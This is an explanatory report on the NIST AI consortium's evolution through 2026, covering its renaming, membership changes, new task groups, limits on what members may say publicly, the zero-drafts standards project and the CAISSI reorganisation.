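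The members' contracts remained in force after the executive order was revoked. These CRADAs ran to January 2029 and rested on an act of Congress (15 U.S.C. 3710a), which a president cannot repeal by executive order. The AI RMF also had a separate legal basis, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The profile had no statute of its own, but NIST had already published it, and revoking the order did not withdraw it.

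### From the institute's renaming to spring 2026

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium's official name remained the AI Safety Institute Consortium for another 11 months.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, listed more than 90 recommended policies. One was to convene "the NIST AI Consortium" to establish a new science of measuring AI. NIST later adopted that name for the consortium and copied the description of its purpose almost word for word.

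Little is known about what members did in these months. FedScoop complained in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This criticism is slightly too strong, because NIST had described three pieces of members' work after the December 2024 meeting, but it is accurate for the period that followed.

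Two NIST presentations from March 2026 suggest that the consortium still had some role. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted the consortium's 290 or more organisations among CAISI's partners, and listed access to private benchmarks and proprietary data as advantages of agreements with partners. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, also from NIST, lists the consortium as one of four sources of advice on draft standards. Neither presentation shows how often members met or what they contributed.

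In May, NIST (2026) described the consortium's research in the Federal Register as "ongoing". Two months later, it told members it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". Both statements could be true if a few projects had continued while most of the consortium was idle.

### The relaunch of 29 May 2026

On 29 May NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and said the consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its new aims included building an "ecosystem" for evaluating AI, investing in science that uses AI, and promoting American AI products. NIST cited the 2020 act, the Action Plan and Executive Order 14179 in place of the revoked order. Trump had issued Executive Order 14179 three days after the revocation.

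FedScoop described the change as part of the administration's move away from "safety". The new name certainly reflects that move, and promoting American products is a different job from finding out whether they are dangerous. The work itself probably changed less, since NIST said much of it would continue and measurement had been central from the start.

NIST also reopened membership, this time without a deadline. In 2023, an organisation that missed the application period had no obvious way to join. NIST now planned to screen every applicant and review applications about twice a year, again first come, first served. It encouraged foreign organisations to apply. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) reported about 200 new applicants by July.

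Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST wanted them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It wrote in its press release that they "must" sign and in the Federal Register that they "may be asked to". By the end of July its Technology Partnerships Office had sent drafts to all original members whose agreements were still active.

The membership then appears to have shrunk. NIST put it at more than 280 in May, but the list it updated on 20 October has only 190 entries, a few of which seem to be duplicates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are still listed, as are Queer in AI and the New York Public Library. The list no longer includes Humane Intelligence, LA Tech4Good, Stability AI, California's technology department or the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

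NIST did not explain the difference. Some organisations may have rejected the amendment, let their agreements lapse, or still had lawyers reviewing the new text. The list doesn't mark new members, so the number of original members remaining could be well below 190.

### Six task groups

NIST replaced the five numbered working groups with six task groups.

| Task group | Its job | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
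| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Help draft a standard on checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | NIST's zero drafts project, which had already chosen this topic |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Support a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts | ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), an existing NIST evaluation programme |
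| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | None stated; the old group on capability evaluations is the closest match |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Make large language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis | None stated in the consortium; NIST's partner is IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services |
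| AI Documentation Cards | Provide templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Overlaps with a zero draft on documenting datasets and models |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Share new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field | Restarted from the original consortium |

Only the last group is explicitly a restart. At least three of the others are tied to projects that NIST or a partner agency runs, so in 2026 the consortium was partly a way to get outside help for existing government programmes.

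NIST did not name a group for the Generative AI Profile, although members had been working on a reporting template for it in 2024. The Documentation Cards group might suit that template, but there is no evidence that NIST moved it there. BENGAL's subject matter is the closest to the profile's. It is intended for intelligence analysts, but it covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models, all of which also concern a hospital or bank using a chatbot.

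Synthetic content also no longer has its own group, but the topic may return in another form. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the May notice, lists authenticating digital content among the consortium's focus areas, along with healthcare, energy and cybersecurity. According to the summary, NIST may also set up separate groups for national security research, choose their members itself and impose extra security rules. This could considerably extend the consortium's scope, because the original agreement excluded national security testing of specific models.

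Incident disclosure still has no group of its own, but NIST has continued to work on it elsewhere. The agency held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026, and its staff edit a proposed international standard for the data in incident reports.

### What members may say in public

The 2026 rules still exclude individuals. A member organisation must name in its CRADA everyone who contributes, including temporary helpers and people who never deal with NIST or another member. If a university hires a new researcher for a consortium project, she cannot contribute until NIST has signed and returned an amendment naming her. NIST said it would process such additions only after the current round of amendments.

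The amendment also limits what members can say about the consortium to a prescribed statement. In that statement, the member says it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. NIST told members not to go beyond this text and said it would "take appropriate action" if they did. Members can share consortium news on social media only if NIST published it first.

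Anyone planning an opinion article or other "external piece" must send NIST the draft, which staff then review and clear with the public affairs office. NIST did not define "external piece", but the term presumably means writing about the consortium, because a rule covering everything a member publishes would be unworkable for a think tank or a large university.

Some of this restriction is understandable, because a software company could easily advertise its membership and customers might think that NIST had approved its product. But the rule covers much more than advertising. For example, White and colleagues' post about LF AI & Data's part in the original consortium would go beyond the permitted statement. The original agreement already kept results private until joint publication. Now members cannot freely describe their participation either, so NIST is almost the only public source on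 the consortium.

### Zero drafts and people outside the consortium

People without a member organisation can still contribute through NIST's "zero drafts" project. A zero draft is an early text that NIST prepares, with outside advice, for a standards body to develop further. Unlike NIST guidance such as the profile, the final standard needs approval by consensus from a recognised standards body.

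NIST started the project because people involved in AI standards wanted them sooner but also wanted a much wider range of experts to take part. For each topic, NIST publishes a concept note or outline, collects comments, writes a fuller draft and collects more comments before submitting the text to a standards body. NIST offered four topics and began with two of them, TEVV and the documentation of datasets and models.

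By March 2026 NIST had released outlines on both. Schlenoff's slides from that summer refer to two "initial 'zero drafts'" released for public comment. NIST may have published fuller drafts in between, or the term may refer to the outlines.

Outsiders can email NIST, send written feedback or speak at listening sessions that other organisations arrange. For example, a privacy researcher working alone could propose that the documentation standard require developers to record whether a dataset contains medical records. She would not need a CRADA or NIST's permission to publish her proposal.

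Her influence would still be limited. NIST chooses the topics and writes the text, and consortium members have a task group devoted to the TEVV draft. Once NIST submits a draft, the standards body decides what to keep. NIST also encourages people to join standards bodies, but following a technical committee for several years takes far more time than sending an email.

### Who runs the consortium

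The Commerce Department placed the consortium under the AI Safety Institute in 2024, but NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) now runs it. NIST's *ITL Super Intelligence Engagement* states that ITL "has established" the consortium, which overstates ITL's role, although ITL was involved from early on through its AI Innovation Lab. Mark Przybocki, who was one of the NIST leads for the volunteers in 2023, introduced ITL's AI programme in the March 2026 slides.

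The consortium kept its name after Trump issued Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, which promoted "Super Intelligence" (SI) as the government's term for AI. CAISI, however, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST retitled its draft cybersecurity guidance for AI the *Cyber SI Profile*. NASA is also updating its communications to follow the order, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page revised in November 2026.

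On 20 October, three weeks after the order, NIST's membership list still had the heading "NIST AI Consortium Members". NIST updated the application page the same day and kept the consortium's name there too, but the page now asks applicants for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", meaning the measurement of AI.

There is little public evidence of what the consortium has done since August. The six groups may well have started on time, but outsiders cannot tell. ITL's list of recent events, updated on 30 September, includes a workshop on data centre security and a webinar on software vulnerabilities, but no consortium meeting. NIST promised a complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members.

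### CAISSI and the White House

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, officials at CAISSI, the institute that once gave the consortium its name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more attention and money.

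The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI had no permanent director, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement, it said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

On 24 November, CAISSI released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it, and in safety testing the task is often a dangerous one. The draft covers methods and does not replace reports on how particular models performed, which Congress had started asking about in August.

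### The profile in late 2026

The Generative AI Profile remains available in its July 2024 version, and NIST still cites the revoked order on the profile's publication page. Schlenoff included the profile in a timeline of AI guidance but warned that approaches designed for older predictive systems are "brittle" when applied to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions.

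NIST does not appear to have announced a revision of the profile, but it is revising the framework on which the profile is based. According to a notice above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The profile has sections on closely related subjects, including information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If the new framework also drops or renumbers any subcategories, the codes on the profile's suggested actions will no longer match it.
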